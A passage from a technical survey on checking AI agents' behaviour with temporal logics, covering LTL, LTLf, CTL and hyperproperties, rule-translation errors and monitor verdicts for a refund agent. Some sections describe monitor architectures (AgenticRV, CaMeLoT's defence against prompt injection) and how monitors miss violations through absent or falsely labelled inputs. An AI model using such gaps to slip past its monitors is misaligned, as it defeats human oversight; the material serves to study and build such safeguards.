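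### Rules that no single run can settle

The remaining limits arise because an LTL formula applies to one trace at a time. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do, so the formula cannot depend on how often a trace occurs or on which other traces exist.

Linear temporal logic cannot express the rule that a refund must lead to a notice with probability at least 99%, because an agent that omits one notice in ten and an agent that omits one in a thousand can have the same set of possible traces. Probabilistic temporal logics such as PCTL can distinguish them, but they require a model with a probability for each move. Some tools, such as ProbGuard, learn this model from recorded runs. The alternative is to estimate the probability from many runs, which leaves a margin of error. For example, an agent that omits 1% of notices has about a 5% chance of completing 300 refunds without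 omitting any.

LTL cannot express equal treatment, because equal treatment is a rule about pairs of runs. Suppose that two customers with the same valid claim must either both receive a refund or both be refused. An agent that always pays such claims complies, and so does one that always refuses them. An LTL formula expressing the rule would therefore have to hold on every trace of both agents. It would then also hold for an agent that breaks the rule by paying some customers and refusing others, because each of that agent's traces is also a trace of one of the first two.

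Rules of this kind are hyperproperties, meaning properties of sets of traces. HyperLTL expresses them by quantifying over traces:

for all traces s and t: (F claimₛ and F claimₜ) → (F refundₛ ↔ F refundₜ)

The comparison takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 conversations form nearly 50 million pairs. The most informative pair may also be missing from the log, because it would be a conversation and a copy that differs only in the customer's name. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in automated fact-checkers, which generally keep no record of whether they would judge a reworded claim the same way.

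### Branching time and CaMeLoT

A company may also want a rule about what the agent could do, such as that a handover to a human must remain possible after every refund. Computation tree logic (CTL) expresses this rule as AG(refund → EF handover), where A means "on every possible continuation" and E means "on at least one". LTL cannot express it. If a compliant agent loses the handover option, every trace it can still produce was already possible before. It therefore still satisfies every LTL formula it satisfied before, even though it now breaks the rule.

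CTL requires a model of how a run could continue, which an observer of a black-box agent does not have. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) obtains one from the agent's plan. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads). In CaMeL, a language model shielded from untrusted text writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT translates this program into a finite-state machine and labels its states with the tools called and the trustworthiness of their inputs. Before any tool runs, the model checker nuXmv tests the machine against CTL formulas. If a formula fails, the planner receives the path that violates it and tries to repair the plan.

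In one banking task, the user asks the agent to check the transaction history and change the password if anything looks suspicious. An LTL response rule would require a password change after every check. CaMeLoT's formula, AG(check → EF change), requires only that the change remain reachable. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that a linear logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper, which is true of their seven policies for a security operations centre but not of this formula. Six of the 20 cases in their final experiment use the path quantifier E, although EF means the same as F on a plan with no branches.

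CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans that its developers built to break those seven policies, whereas a simplified CaMeL rejected one. The developers had designed the policies to exceed what CaMeL can state, so this result confirms a difference in expressive power but is little evidence of how often such plans arise. In the 20-case experiment, a language model extracted the requirements and fixed code turned them into CTL. The formulas blocked all 20 bad plans and passed all 20 good ones, and the plans were again written by hand. A broader comparison used 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The plan failed to do the job under both systems in 22 tasks, and the systems agreed on 59 of the other 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL used facts known only at run time, such as who may read a file, to block plans.

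The finite-state machine ignores the conditions attached to branches and loops, so it includes paths that the program can never take. For rules with A, this means CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan. For rules with E, CaMeLoT may accept a plan that breaks the rule, because the machine may contain a path to the password change even if the condition on that path can never be true.

### One monitor or several

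A company with many of these rules could use one very expressive logic and accept its full overhead for every rule, or use a different monitor for each kind of rule. Ferrando argues for using different monitors. The AgenticRV architecture sends each monitor only the events and fields it needs, translates the verdicts into a common vocabulary, and can block a tool call if any mandatory monitor rejects it.

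Ferrando tested two monitors on the incident agent, using seven scripted sequences of actions that contained 34 tool requests in total. One monitor checked the past-time formula for approvals and checkpoints, which also forbade reports flagged as secret. The other was an ordinary program that compared each outgoing report's destination with a list and searched its text for a marker of a secret key.

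| Active monitors | Unsafe requests executed (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| temporal formula only | 2 | 0 |
| report program only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The report program missed an absent approval and an outdated one because it kept no history. The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report falsely labelled "not secret". Both of the monitor's misses came from its inputs, not from a limit of temporal logic. It never received the destination, which the formula could have checked with a proposition for *permitted destination*. Any monitor that relied on the false label would have made the same mistake, whatever logic it used.

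The experiment is therefore better evidence for another of Ferrando's points, that a monitor must receive enough information to distinguish any two histories for which the rule requires different answers. If two such histories look the same to a monitor, it cannot always be right, whatever logic it uses.

These sequences involved no language model, and Ferrando chose them so that each monitor would be needed. Four other runs, one for each scenario, used a small language model, but that is too few to estimate how often either monitor would matter in practice. The framework itself adds little delay. Eight test monitors that did no real checking raised the time for a tool call from 0.30 to 1.17 milliseconds.

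## Turning a written rule into a formula

Most rules that people write in temporal logic have one of a few shapes, so an author can often pick a shape from a catalogue and fill in the propositions. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) presents such a catalogue for engineers who found the logic hard to write. Its motivating example is the rule that, between a call from a floor and the opening of the doors there, an elevator may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL this rule needs five until operators, each nested inside the one before.

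### Patterns and scopes

The table lists the five basic patterns, their formulas when they apply to the whole run, and how many of the specifications that Dwyer and colleagues later collected follow each one.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never occurs | G(not p) | 85 |
| Universality | p is true at every step | G p | 119 |
| Existence | p occurs at some step | F p | 26 |
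| Precedence | p does not occur before s | (not p) W s | 26 |
| Response | s follows every p | G(p → F s) | 245 |

R1 is a precedence rule with *refund* as p and *verified* as s, and R2 is a response rule. The catalogue itself has two versions of precedence. The 1999 paper uses the strict version, like the release version of R1, while the table gives the weak-until version from Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*.

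A scope restricts a pattern to part of the run: before an event, after it, between two events, or after one event until another. Suppose the agent must pay no refunds once it has handed the conversation to a human. This is absence with the scope "after handover":

G(handover → G(not refund))

The scope includes the handover step, so a refund at that step breaks the rule. If no handover ever happens, the formula is true.

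Choosing between similar scopes takes care. A company might forbid refunds between a fraud warning and its clearance. The catalogue's "between" formula applies only if the clearance eventually comes, so an agent could pay a refund after a warning that nobody ever clears. The "after … until" scope closes this gap:

G((flagged and not cleared) → ((not refund) W cleared))

Even the catalogue is not completely reliable. For "s precedes p, after q", Specification Patterns gives the formula G(not q) or F(q and ((not p) W s)). Let q be a complaint, p a refund and s a manager's review. Suppose the agent receives a complaint, pays a refund without a review, and then receives a second complaint. The formula is true if no refund follows the second complaint, even though the first refund was not reviewed. If the scope starts at the first complaint, the formula should instead be (not q) W (q and ((not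 p) W s)).

Software that fills in the templates can also introduce errors. The fortiss bug report *Incorrect LTL Property Generation for Universality and Absence Before Patterns* (2019) describes a tool that used the wrong proposition in two templates. For "no p before r", it produced F p → ((not p) U r) instead of the defined formula, F r → ((not p) U r). Both formulas are well formed, but only the second is true on a run in which p occurs and r never does.

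Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and matched 511 of them (92%) to a pattern. The response, universality and absence patterns made up about 80% of the total, and about the same share of specifications applied to the whole run. The matching was generous. About ten specifications were clearly wrong, and Dwyer and colleagues counted these as matches where they could tell what the writer had meant. Another 49 matched only because the catalogue gained two new variants of response during the survey, one of which requires the response at the next step. Without those 49, the share that matched is 83%.

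The collection came from fields such as hardware, communication protocols and avionics, so rules for AI agents may be distributed differently across the patterns. It also does not show that patterns prevent mistakes. Dwyer and colleagues believed they do, but had only anecdotal evidence, largely from one author's teaching.

### One sentence, five formulas

A catalogue helps only once the author knows which rule they want. "Notify the customer after a refund" is compatible with at least five formulas, although it looks like a response rule. The last four columns of the table show short traces, each followed by infinitely many empty steps.

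| Reading | Formula | notice, refund | refund, notice, refund | refund, refund, notice | refund, nothing, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If there is any refund, a notice at some point | F refund → F notified | true | true | true | true |
| A notice after at least one refund | F refund → F(refund and F notified) | false | true | true | true |
| A notice after every refund (R2) | G(refund → F notified) | false | false | true | true |
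| A separate notice for each refund | G(refund → X((not refund) U notified)) | false | false | false | true |
| A notice at the step after each refund | G(refund → X notified) | false | false | false | false |

Each reading is stricter than the one above it, and each trace satisfies the formula in one row but violates the formula in the next. A test set containing only a refund with a notice at the next step would not distinguish the five formulas, because that trace satisfies all of them.

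The word "after" may also mean that the agent must not announce a refund before paying it, perhaps because payments sometimes fail. This is a precedence rule, written (not notified) W refund. The trace "notice, refund, notice" satisfies all five formulas in the table but violates this one. A company that wants both precedence and response has to write a rule for each, and Dwyer and colleagues note that the two often go together.

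### Rules satisfied because nothing happened

An agent that never pays a refund satisfies R2, because the left side of the implication is false at every step. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. To test for it, one can replace the part of the formula that should have affected the result, here F notified, with "false". R2 then becomes G(refund → false), which is equivalent to G(not refund). If a run also satisfies that formula, its notices did not affect the result.

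Vacuous satisfaction is often harmless, since a customer who only asks about opening hours should not trigger an alarm. It is misleading when someone treats a satisfied rule as evidence of good conduct. A thousand conversations without a violation of R2 provide no evidence about notices if none of them included a refund, or if a misspelt name in the formula meant that *refund* was never true. An audit can guard against both problems by reporting the number of refunds beside the number of violations.

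*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated home and counted a run as safe if it broke none of a set of temporal rules. On long tasks, an agent built on Gemma-3-27B was safe in 87.6% of runs, far more than any other agent. However, it completed only 4.8% of the tasks and was both safe and successful in only 1.8% of runs. Much of its safety was probably vacuous, since an agent that seldom gets as far as lighting a candle has few chances to put a lit one next to a towel.

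### How people misread formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with LTL. Over two years they ran three written surveys and one round in which participants reasoned aloud. The participants were students learning the logic and researchers in formal methods, robotics and related fields. They translated between formulas and English in both directions, and judged whether traces satisfied given formulas. They made the most errors when translating English into LTL, which is what someone turning a written rule into a formula has to do.

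One recurring mistake was to leave out G, as if a rule automatically applied at every step. Without G, R2 becomes refund → F notified, which applies only to a refund at step 0 and is true of any run that doesn't start with one. Other participants read U as if its second event never had to occur, or as if its first event had to stop when the second began. In a 2024 follow-up that also covered LTLf, Greenman and colleagues found that even experts made errors.

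### Translation by language models

Alamdari and colleagues expect companies to state most of their rules in ordinary language and to have many of them translated automatically into formulas. Three tools from 2023 show the main approaches. NL2LTL uses a language model to match each sentence to a template, in the style of the Declare templates for business processes, and then fills in the propositions. NL2TL replaces the concrete events in a sentence with placeholders, so that its model only has to learn the temporal structure. Some later methods take a similar approach and first break a long requirement into simpler parts. nl2spec lists phrases from the sentence with a piece of formula for each, and the user can correct these pieces before the model assembles the full formula.

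In their review of this work, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time, but that the formula often fails to capture the intended rule. They found no study of open-ended domains in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning. Their most prominent figure, that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations have the right meaning, comes from a benchmark for the Planning Domain Definition Language, a language for describing planning problems, rather than for LTL.

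### SENTINEL's test of equivalence

Comparing the text of two LTL formulas is not enough to tell whether they have the same meaning, because formulas such as "not G p" and "F(not p)" look different but are equivalent. Zhan and colleagues gave language models safety rules in English and the available propositions, then compared the resulting formulas with reference formulas in two stages. A parser first rejected any formula that broke the grammar. Software then converted both formulas into Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that accept exactly the infinite traces on which a formula is true.

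To compare a reference formula with a candidate, the software searches for a trace that satisfies both the reference and the negation of the candidate. It combines the automata for these two formulas and checks whether the result accepts any trace. It then swaps the reference and the candidate and repeats the search. The reference and the candidate are equivalent if neither search finds a trace.

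Suppose the reference is R1 and a model writes the candidate (not refund) U verified. The first search finds the trace of empty steps, which satisfies R1 but not the candidate. The second search finds nothing, because the candidate implies R1. The candidate is therefore too strict, and the trace from the first search is an example of behaviour it wrongly rejects.

The table gives the percentage of formulas with syntax errors and the percentage equivalent to the reference, for all rules together and for state rules and ordering rules separately. State rules forbid a situation, such as a liquid next to electronics. Ordering rules concern sequence, such as switching an appliance off at some point after switching it on.

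| Model | Syntax errors | Equivalent, all rules | State rules | Ordering rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 94.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0 | 66.0 | 50.2 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 36.7 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.6 | 29.1 | 18.7 | 74.8 |

Two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reached 76.4% and 71.4% across all rules. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, reached about 1% or less.

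The ordering rules were easier than the state rules, which is surprising because order is what temporal logic adds to ordinary logic. Zhan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the state rules to conditional prohibitions, such as "when the stove is on, keep paper away from it", where the model must identify the condition and attach it to the right objects. The test may also count harmless differences between formulas as errors. The automata treat propositions as unrelated symbols, so "the stove is off" and "it is not the case that the stove is on" differ unless an earlier step has put them into the same form. GPT-5 wrote no ill-formed formulas and got almost no ordering rules wrong, so its 36.7% on state rules may partly reflect such differences.

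The high scores on ordering rules don't show how well models would translate R1. The ordering templates printed in the paper are response rules, rules about the next step, and one rule with "until", but no precedence rules. The English was also unusually close to the logic, because four experts wrote the templates first and annotators then supplied a sentence for each formula, so it left less open to interpretation than a manager's memo would.

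Zhan and colleagues also compared how safely models planned household tasks when given safety rules in LTL, the same rules in English, or no rules. For the four larger models in the table, English rules raised the share of safe plans by 4 to 11 percentage points compared with no rules, and LTL added only another 0.6 to 2.3 points. This suggests that the formulas are useful mainly because software can check plans against them, and much less as instructions to the model.

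### Well formed, but not what the author meant

Equivalence to a reference is useful only if the reference is right. One of SENTINEL's rules reads, in English, that an unplugged appliance must be off until someone plugs it in again. The reference is:

G(unplugged → (off U plugged in))

A robot that unplugs a toaster and leaves it safely unplugged forever violates this formula. As with R1, weak until would fit the evident purpose better, but a model that used it would count as wrong. The experts had checked the syntax of their templates, but a syntax check cannot reveal this kind of mistake.

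Rules can also conflict with the task. In a sample cooking task in the paper, the oven is on in the goal state, but one of the safety rules requires the oven, once on, to be off at some later step. No finite plan that ends in the goal state can satisfy that rule, even though the formula faithfully translates a sensible sentence.

The most promising safeguard is to show the author example traces. When two candidate formulas differ, the search described above can find a trace on which they disagree, and software can turn it into a question such as "The agent pays two refunds and then sends one notice. Is that allowed?" The author can answer without knowing LTL, and the answer rules out at least one candidate. The method can only distinguish between readings that someone has proposed. If every candidate allows a notice to precede the refund, the method won't produce a question about it.

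In back-translation, a program turns the formula into English and the author compares the result with the original sentence. This can expose a missing "always". It is less likely to expose a wrong choice between U and W, because a natural translation of either contains the word "until".

The rule's author can also confirm the formula directly, piece by piece, as in nl2spec. The misreadings that Greenman and colleagues found are again a problem here, because a person who would leave out a G may not notice when a model does. Dantas and colleagues report that dialogue with the user reduces errors of meaning, but that these errors persist for new or ambiguous requirements.

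### The formalism trap

All these replies assume that some formula would capture the rule. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) deny this for social concepts such as fairness. They argue that no mathematical definition can settle what fairness requires, because that depends on context and procedure, and the people affected can dispute it. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to see this the formalism trap.

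The objection applies to rules about order, such as R1 and R2. R2 is meant to ensure that customers know about their money, but an agent can satisfy it by sending a notice in a language the customer cannot read, provided that the message still counts as *notified*. R1 is meant to protect account holders, but an agent that makes the identity check so tedious that most of them give up still satisfies it. Zhan and colleagues similarly concede that privacy and other social norms do not always map neatly to temporal operators and often have to be approximated by forbidden states.

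The objection is much weaker for a rule such as "no transaction above $10,000 without a human's authorisation", which is almost entirely about the order of events. For rules that lose more of their meaning when written as formulas, a company can treat the formula as a minimum requirement and the prose as the authority. Someone then has to read conversations that the monitor has passed, because the monitor will not flag an agent that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose.

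## What can be concluded before a run has ended

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but at any point a monitor has only finitely many steps to evaluate. After step 2 of trace A, the agent has paid a refund but not yet sent a notice. Whether R2 is true depends on later steps, so the monitor needs another rule for what to report in the meantime. One approach treats the steps so far as the start of an infinite trace and checks whether the formula has the same truth value on every continuation. Another evaluates the formula as if the steps so far were the complete run.

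### Good and bad prefixes

A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi singled out two kinds, which settle a formula's truth value whatever comes next:

- A prefix is bad for φ if no infinite continuation of it satisfies φ.
- A prefix is good for φ if every infinite continuation of it satisfies φ.

Trace B up to step 1 is a bad prefix for R1. Trace A up to step 1 is a good prefix, because no refund after the verification can break the rule. Extending a bad or good prefix doesn't change its status, so a monitor that reports either one never has to retract it.

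Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, built a three-valued semantics called LTL3 on this distinction. The formulas are those of LTL, and the verdict on φ after a prefix u is:

- true, if u is good for φ;
- false, if u is bad for φ;
- undecided, if some continuations of u satisfy φ and others do not.

Alamdari and colleagues adopted LTL3 for language-model agents and called the third verdict "not violated or satisfied yet". The table applies LTL3 to the refund agent.

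| After step | Trace A | R1 on A | R2 on A | R3 on A | Trace B | R1 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | undecided | undecided | undecided | nothing | undecided |
| 1 | verified | true | undecided | undecided | refund | false |
| 2 | refund | true | undecided | undecided | verified | false |
| 3 | nothing | true | undecided | undecided | | |
| 4 | notified | true | undecided | undecided | | |

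R2 and R3 have the same column for different reasons. R2 can never become true or false. R3 allows two further steps for the notice, so it would have become false at step 4 if the notice had not come. It can never become true, because the agent can always pay another refund and miss the deadline.

Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users. In their example, a C++ program creates certain objects before its main part begins, in an order the language does not define. A thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel with the rest) may then start before the locks it needs have been created. The formula (not spawn) U init forbids this, where *spawn* means that a thread starts and *init* that setup is complete. Until one of these events happens, a two-valued monitor has to give either a false alarm or a premature all-clear.

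A monitor cannot always work out the LTL3 verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Suppose the company adds the rule that the agent sends no notices once it has handed the conversation to a human, G(handover → G(not notified)). The agent pays a refund and hands over at the next step without having sent a notice. R2 is undecided because a notice could still come, and so is the new rule because the agent has not broken it. Their conjunction is already false, because the notice that R2 requires would violate the new rule, but two monitors that each watch one rule would not detect this.

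### Rules that no finite run can settle

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite extension of it is good or bad. After an ugly prefix the verdict will stay undecided however long the run continues, so an LTL3 monitor might as well stop. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

R2 is not monitorable. Let u be any finite sequence of steps. Because R2 is a liveness property, some continuation of u satisfies it. A continuation with one refund step followed by empty steps forever violates it. Hence u is neither a good prefix nor a bad one. Since u was arbitrary, the same is true of all its extensions, so every prefix, including the empty one, is ugly.

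Some formulas can be settled early in a run but not later. The conjunction of R1 and R2 becomes false if the agent pays a refund before any verification. Once the agent has verified the customer, R1 is permanently true and only R2 remains open, so the prefix is ugly. If a company combined the two rules into one formula and checked only the LTL3 verdict, it would see "undecided" forever after step 1 of trace A and could not tell from the verdict that R1 had been satisfied. Separate monitors for R1 and R2 avoid this problem, but they miss conflicts such as the one with the handover.

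Every safety property is monitorable, and so is every guarantee property (the complement of a safety property), such as F verified. Bauer and colleagues showed that the monitorable formulas also include some that belong to neither class. One of their examples has the form:

((working or waiting) U closed) or G working

The formula is true if the agent keeps working forever and false if it keeps waiting forever, but no finite prefix of either trace is enough to establish the verdict. The formula still has no ugly prefix, because as long as it is undecided, closing the case would make it true and a step with none of the three propositions would make it false.

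If a monitor for a safety property never reports a violation on an infinite trace, the trace satisfies the property. But for the formula about working and waiting, the monitor can return "undecided" forever both on a trace that satisfies the formula and on one that violates it.

### LTLf and the last step

Many runs of an AI agent do end, and for those the second approach is available. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined LTLf, which keeps the grammar of LTL but evaluates formulas on a finite trace with steps 0 to n. The truth conditions change only where they would refer to a step after n:

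- X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i+1.
- φ U ψ keeps its usual condition, except that the step at which ψ is true must be step n or earlier.

X is the strong next operator, so even "X true" is false at the last step, n. The weak next, defined as not X(not φ), differs from X only at step n. The law that not X p is equivalent to X(not p) fails on finite traces, because X p and X(not p) are both false at step n.

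F p now means that p occurs before the run ends, and G p that p holds until the run ends. Their expansion laws need different versions of next:

- F p = p or X F p
- G p = p and weak-next G p

At the last step, the first law gives F p = (p or false) and the second gives G p = (p and true), so both formulas reduce to p. GF p requires F p at every step, including the last, so p must be true at the last step. If p is true at the last step, then F p is true at every step, so GF p is true. GF p is therefore equivalent to "p is true at the last step", and a similar argument shows the same for FG p. For the refund agent, GF notified and FG notified would both mean only that the run ends with a notice.

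R2 also places an F inside a G, but the implication between them preserves its meaning. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that such a formula is still interesting on finite traces. Under LTLf, R2 requires every refund to have a notice before the run ends, so a completed log can violate it, as trace B does if it ends after step 2.

#### Adding empty steps instead

A finished run can be checked with ordinary LTL if it is extended forever with empty steps, but the answer sometimes differs from the LTLf answer. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if the two answers always agree, and give a test for this that any LTL reasoner can run. In their version, an end marker is true at every added step and all other propositions are false. They tested 18 rule templates from business-process modelling, and 17 passed,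 including precedence and response. R1 and R2 therefore get the same truth value either way. A formula such as G verified may not, because verified is false at every added step.

The template that failed was supposed to prevent one task from being followed directly by another. Because it used strong next, it also prohibited runs from ending with the first task, a restriction missing from its informal description. De Giacomo and colleagues repaired it with weak next. The same mistake would be easy to make for the refund agent. The formula G(refund → X(not refund)), meant to stop two refunds in a row, is false on every run that ends with a refund.

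Either version of next can be right for R3. If a conversation ends one step after a refund and the agent has sent no notice, R3 is false under strong next, because the notice never came, and true under weak next, because the agent still had a step left to send it.

### Four verdicts for an unfinished run

LTLf by itself is a poor basis for monitoring a run in progress. Under LTLf, R2 is violated after step 2 of trace A and satisfied after step 4, and nothing marks the first verdict as provisional. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) states two principles for monitors. Under impartiality, a monitor must not report true or false while some continuation could still lead to the opposite result. Under anticipation, it must report true or false as soon as every continuation leads to the same result. No two-valued semantics can be impartial. LTL3 meets both principles,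 but its verdict on R2 is "undecided" whether or not a customer is waiting for a notice.

Their solution, RV-LTL, uses the LTL3 verdict when that is true or false. Otherwise it evaluates the formula as if the run had ended and marks the result as provisional. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, define the four verdicts entirely on finite traces:

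| Verdict | The trace so far | Its finite continuations |
|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | satisfies φ | all satisfy φ |
| currently satisfied | satisfies φ | at least one violates φ |
| currently violated | violates φ | at least one satisfies φ |
| permanently violated | violates φ | all violate φ |

Applied to the refund agent, with strong next in R3, this gives:

| After step | Trace A | R1 on A | R2 on A | R3 on A | Trace B | R1 on B |
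|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | nothing | currently satisfied |
| 1 | verified | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | refund | permanently violated |
| 2 | refund | permanently satisfied | **currently violated** | **currently violated** | verified | permanently violated |
| 3 | nothing | permanently satisfied | **currently violated** | **currently violated** | | |
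| 4 | notified | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | | |

R1 receives permanent verdicts exactly where LTL3 gave true and false. The improvement is in R2, whose verdict now changes when the agent pays the refund and changes back when it sends the notice. R3's verdict changes in the same way on this trace. If the agent had not sent a notice at step 4, R3 would have become permanently violated, while R2 would have remained currently violated.

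With weak next, R3 would have been currently satisfied at every step of trace A. If the notice had not come, the verdict would have gone directly from currently satisfied to permanently violated at step 4. Strong next is therefore better for a company that wants a warning while it can still act.

The provisional verdicts can also help reveal a badly chosen operator. R1 and the stricter formula (not refund) U verified have the same LTL3 verdict after every prefix, because both are undecided until the first verification or refund, which settles them in the same way. Their provisional verdicts can differ, however. If the customer only asks about opening hours, R1 is "currently satisfied" throughout the conversation, while the U version is "currently violated".

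Bauer and colleagues named the provisional verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". The later names are better because the definition does not involve likelihood. After step 2 of trace A, R2 would be "presumably false" even though the agent is behaving correctly. Estimating the probability that the notice will not come requires other methods.

#### Finite and infinite continuations

The two versions of the scheme can disagree, because RV-LTL bases its permanent verdicts on infinite continuations. Applied to a conversation, a formula given by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali requires at least one question, an answer after every question, another question after every answer, and never a question and an answer in the same step. An endless conversation can satisfy this, but a finite one cannot, because nothing follows its last question or answer. The formula is therefore permanently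 violated from the start on finite traces, but only "presumably false" under RV-LTL until a question and an answer occur in the same step.

Winkler and colleagues remark that every LTLf formula is monitorable, whereas some LTL formulas are not. This is true in the weaker sense that a finite trace always either satisfies or violates an LTLf formula as things stand, so the monitor can always report which. A permanent verdict may still be out of reach, since R2 never gets one on finite traces either.

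Anticipation is also harder when rules contain numbers. Winkler and colleagues consider the rule that a value must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some step. After the values 0 and 3, the rule is permanently violated, because the value has passed 2 and must keep rising. A monitor that ignored how the numbers constrain each other would report the rule as only currently violated. No algorithm can always determine which of the four verdicts applies to a rule with arithmetic.

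### Agents whose runs end and services that do not

For an agent that handles one conversation at a time, LTLf and the four verdicts are the natural choice. When the conversation closes, the provisional verdict becomes final, so "currently satisfied" becomes "satisfied" and "currently violated" becomes "violated". Under LTL3, an auditor would have to record every conversation as undecided on R2, including those where the agent paid a refund and never mentioned it.

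This depends on knowing when a run has ended. A customer who stops typing leaves no closing event, so the company has to choose a time limit. If it ends the run when the chat ends but emails its notices overnight, R2 will be violated even in conversations where the customer later gets the notice. The company should then keep the run open until the case is closed.

A log cut short by a crash needs separate treatment, since the agent might have sent the notice in the missing part. Bauer and colleagues describe two semantics for cut-off traces, both by Cindy Eisner and colleagues. Roughly, a formula holds under the weak view unless the recorded steps refute it, and under the strong view only if they establish it. If trace A is cut off after step 2, R2 holds under the weak view but not under the strong view. Reporting both results would show an auditor that the log doesn't settle whether R2 holds.

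Infinite traces are the more faithful model for a service that never stops. LTL3 is enough for safety rules, where the operator mainly wants to know about violations, but it does not help with R2. RV-LTL's provisional verdicts still show whether a refund is awaiting a notice, but they never become final because the trace never ends. To get a final verdict, the company can add a deadline, as in R3, which makes a missed notice a definite violation, or it can divide the service's activity into one trace per customer or per refund, each with its own end.

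A rule like GF notified, which requires that another notice always come eventually, can't be fixed this way unless the company is willing to change its meaning. On a finite piece of the trace, the rule would only test whether the piece ends with a notice. A limit on the gap between notices could be checked, but it would be stricter than the original rule.

In a long-running service, R1 stays violated after the first premature refund, so the monitor would not report later ones. Alamdari and colleagues restart the monitor after a violation so that it can detect further violations. For R1, the company should not also restart it after a permanently satisfied verdict. A restart after step 1 of trace A would erase the monitor's record of the verification, and the monitor would then report the legitimate refund at step 2 as a violation.

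### What to do when a rule is currently violated

Under a response rule such as R2, even a compliant run is "currently violated" between the refund and the notice, unless the agent sends the notice in the same step as the refund. An operator who treated this verdict as an alarm would get one for almost every refund. Automatically freezing the agent at this point would be worse, because the agent could not then send the notice that the rule requires.

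The verdict is more useful as a list of rules that still need to be satisfied. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali call a rule pending if the trace so far does not satisfy it, and allow a run to end only when no rule is pending. Similarly, if the refund agent tries to close a conversation in which R2 is currently violated, the software could block the attempt and remind the agent to send the notice. The customer can still leave before then, but the agent or a member of staff can send the notice afterwards.

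The operator should also record how long the verdict has lasted, because R2 sets no deadline. If most notices follow within an hour, a refund that has gone a day without one deserves attention, even though the formula can still come true. If the company would act every time a delay passed a certain length, it should write that limit into the rule.

A permanently violated verdict calls for a different response, since nothing the agent does later can repair the trace. The operator can stop the agent, reverse the payment or report the incident. Someone may need to check the record first, because the verdict is permanent only with respect to the propositions in the trace. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's final verdicts are correct if the labelling function never makes a mistake. If it missed a genuine verification, the monitor will report a proper refund as a permanent violation.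 The opposite error is harder to notice. If the labelling function wrongly marks *verified* at step 1, R1 becomes permanently satisfied, and the monitor will accept every later refund in that conversation.

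## How a monitor is built from a formula

The four verdicts are defined in terms of all possible continuations of a run, and a monitor cannot check infinitely many continuations one by one. One solution is to compile the formula, before the run starts, into an automaton whose states are labelled with the verdicts. Another is progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy.

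### Compiling R1 and R2 into an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has finitely many states and exactly one move from each state for each possible step. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) builds the monitor in two stages. It first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may allow several moves for the same step and accepts a trace if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Each state stands for a set of formulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, and the expansion laws determine the moves. Suppose the agent has paid a refund and still owes a notice, so the current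 state contains F notified and R2. Because F notified is equivalent to "notified or X F notified", a step with a notice allows two moves, one that drops F notified and one that keeps it.

The second stage removes the choice by keeping track of all the states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in. Standard algorithms then merge any states that no continuation can distinguish. For R1 and R2 joined by "and", four states remain:

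| State | Moves | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (the start) | a refund without verification leads to Failed; a verification leads to Clear, or to Owed if the same step has a refund and no notice; other steps change nothing | yes |
| Clear: verified, no notice owed | a refund without a notice in the same step leads to Owed; other steps change nothing | yes |
| Owed: verified, notice owed | a notice leads to Clear; other steps change nothing | no |
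| Failed | no step changes anything | no |

The automaton for R1 has three states and the one for R2 has two, so the combination could have needed six. It needs only four. A notice cannot be owed while the agent is still waiting to verify, because the refund would already have broken R1, so one state is never reached. After a failure, it no longer matters whether a notice is owed, so two states merge into one.

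### Marking the states with verdicts

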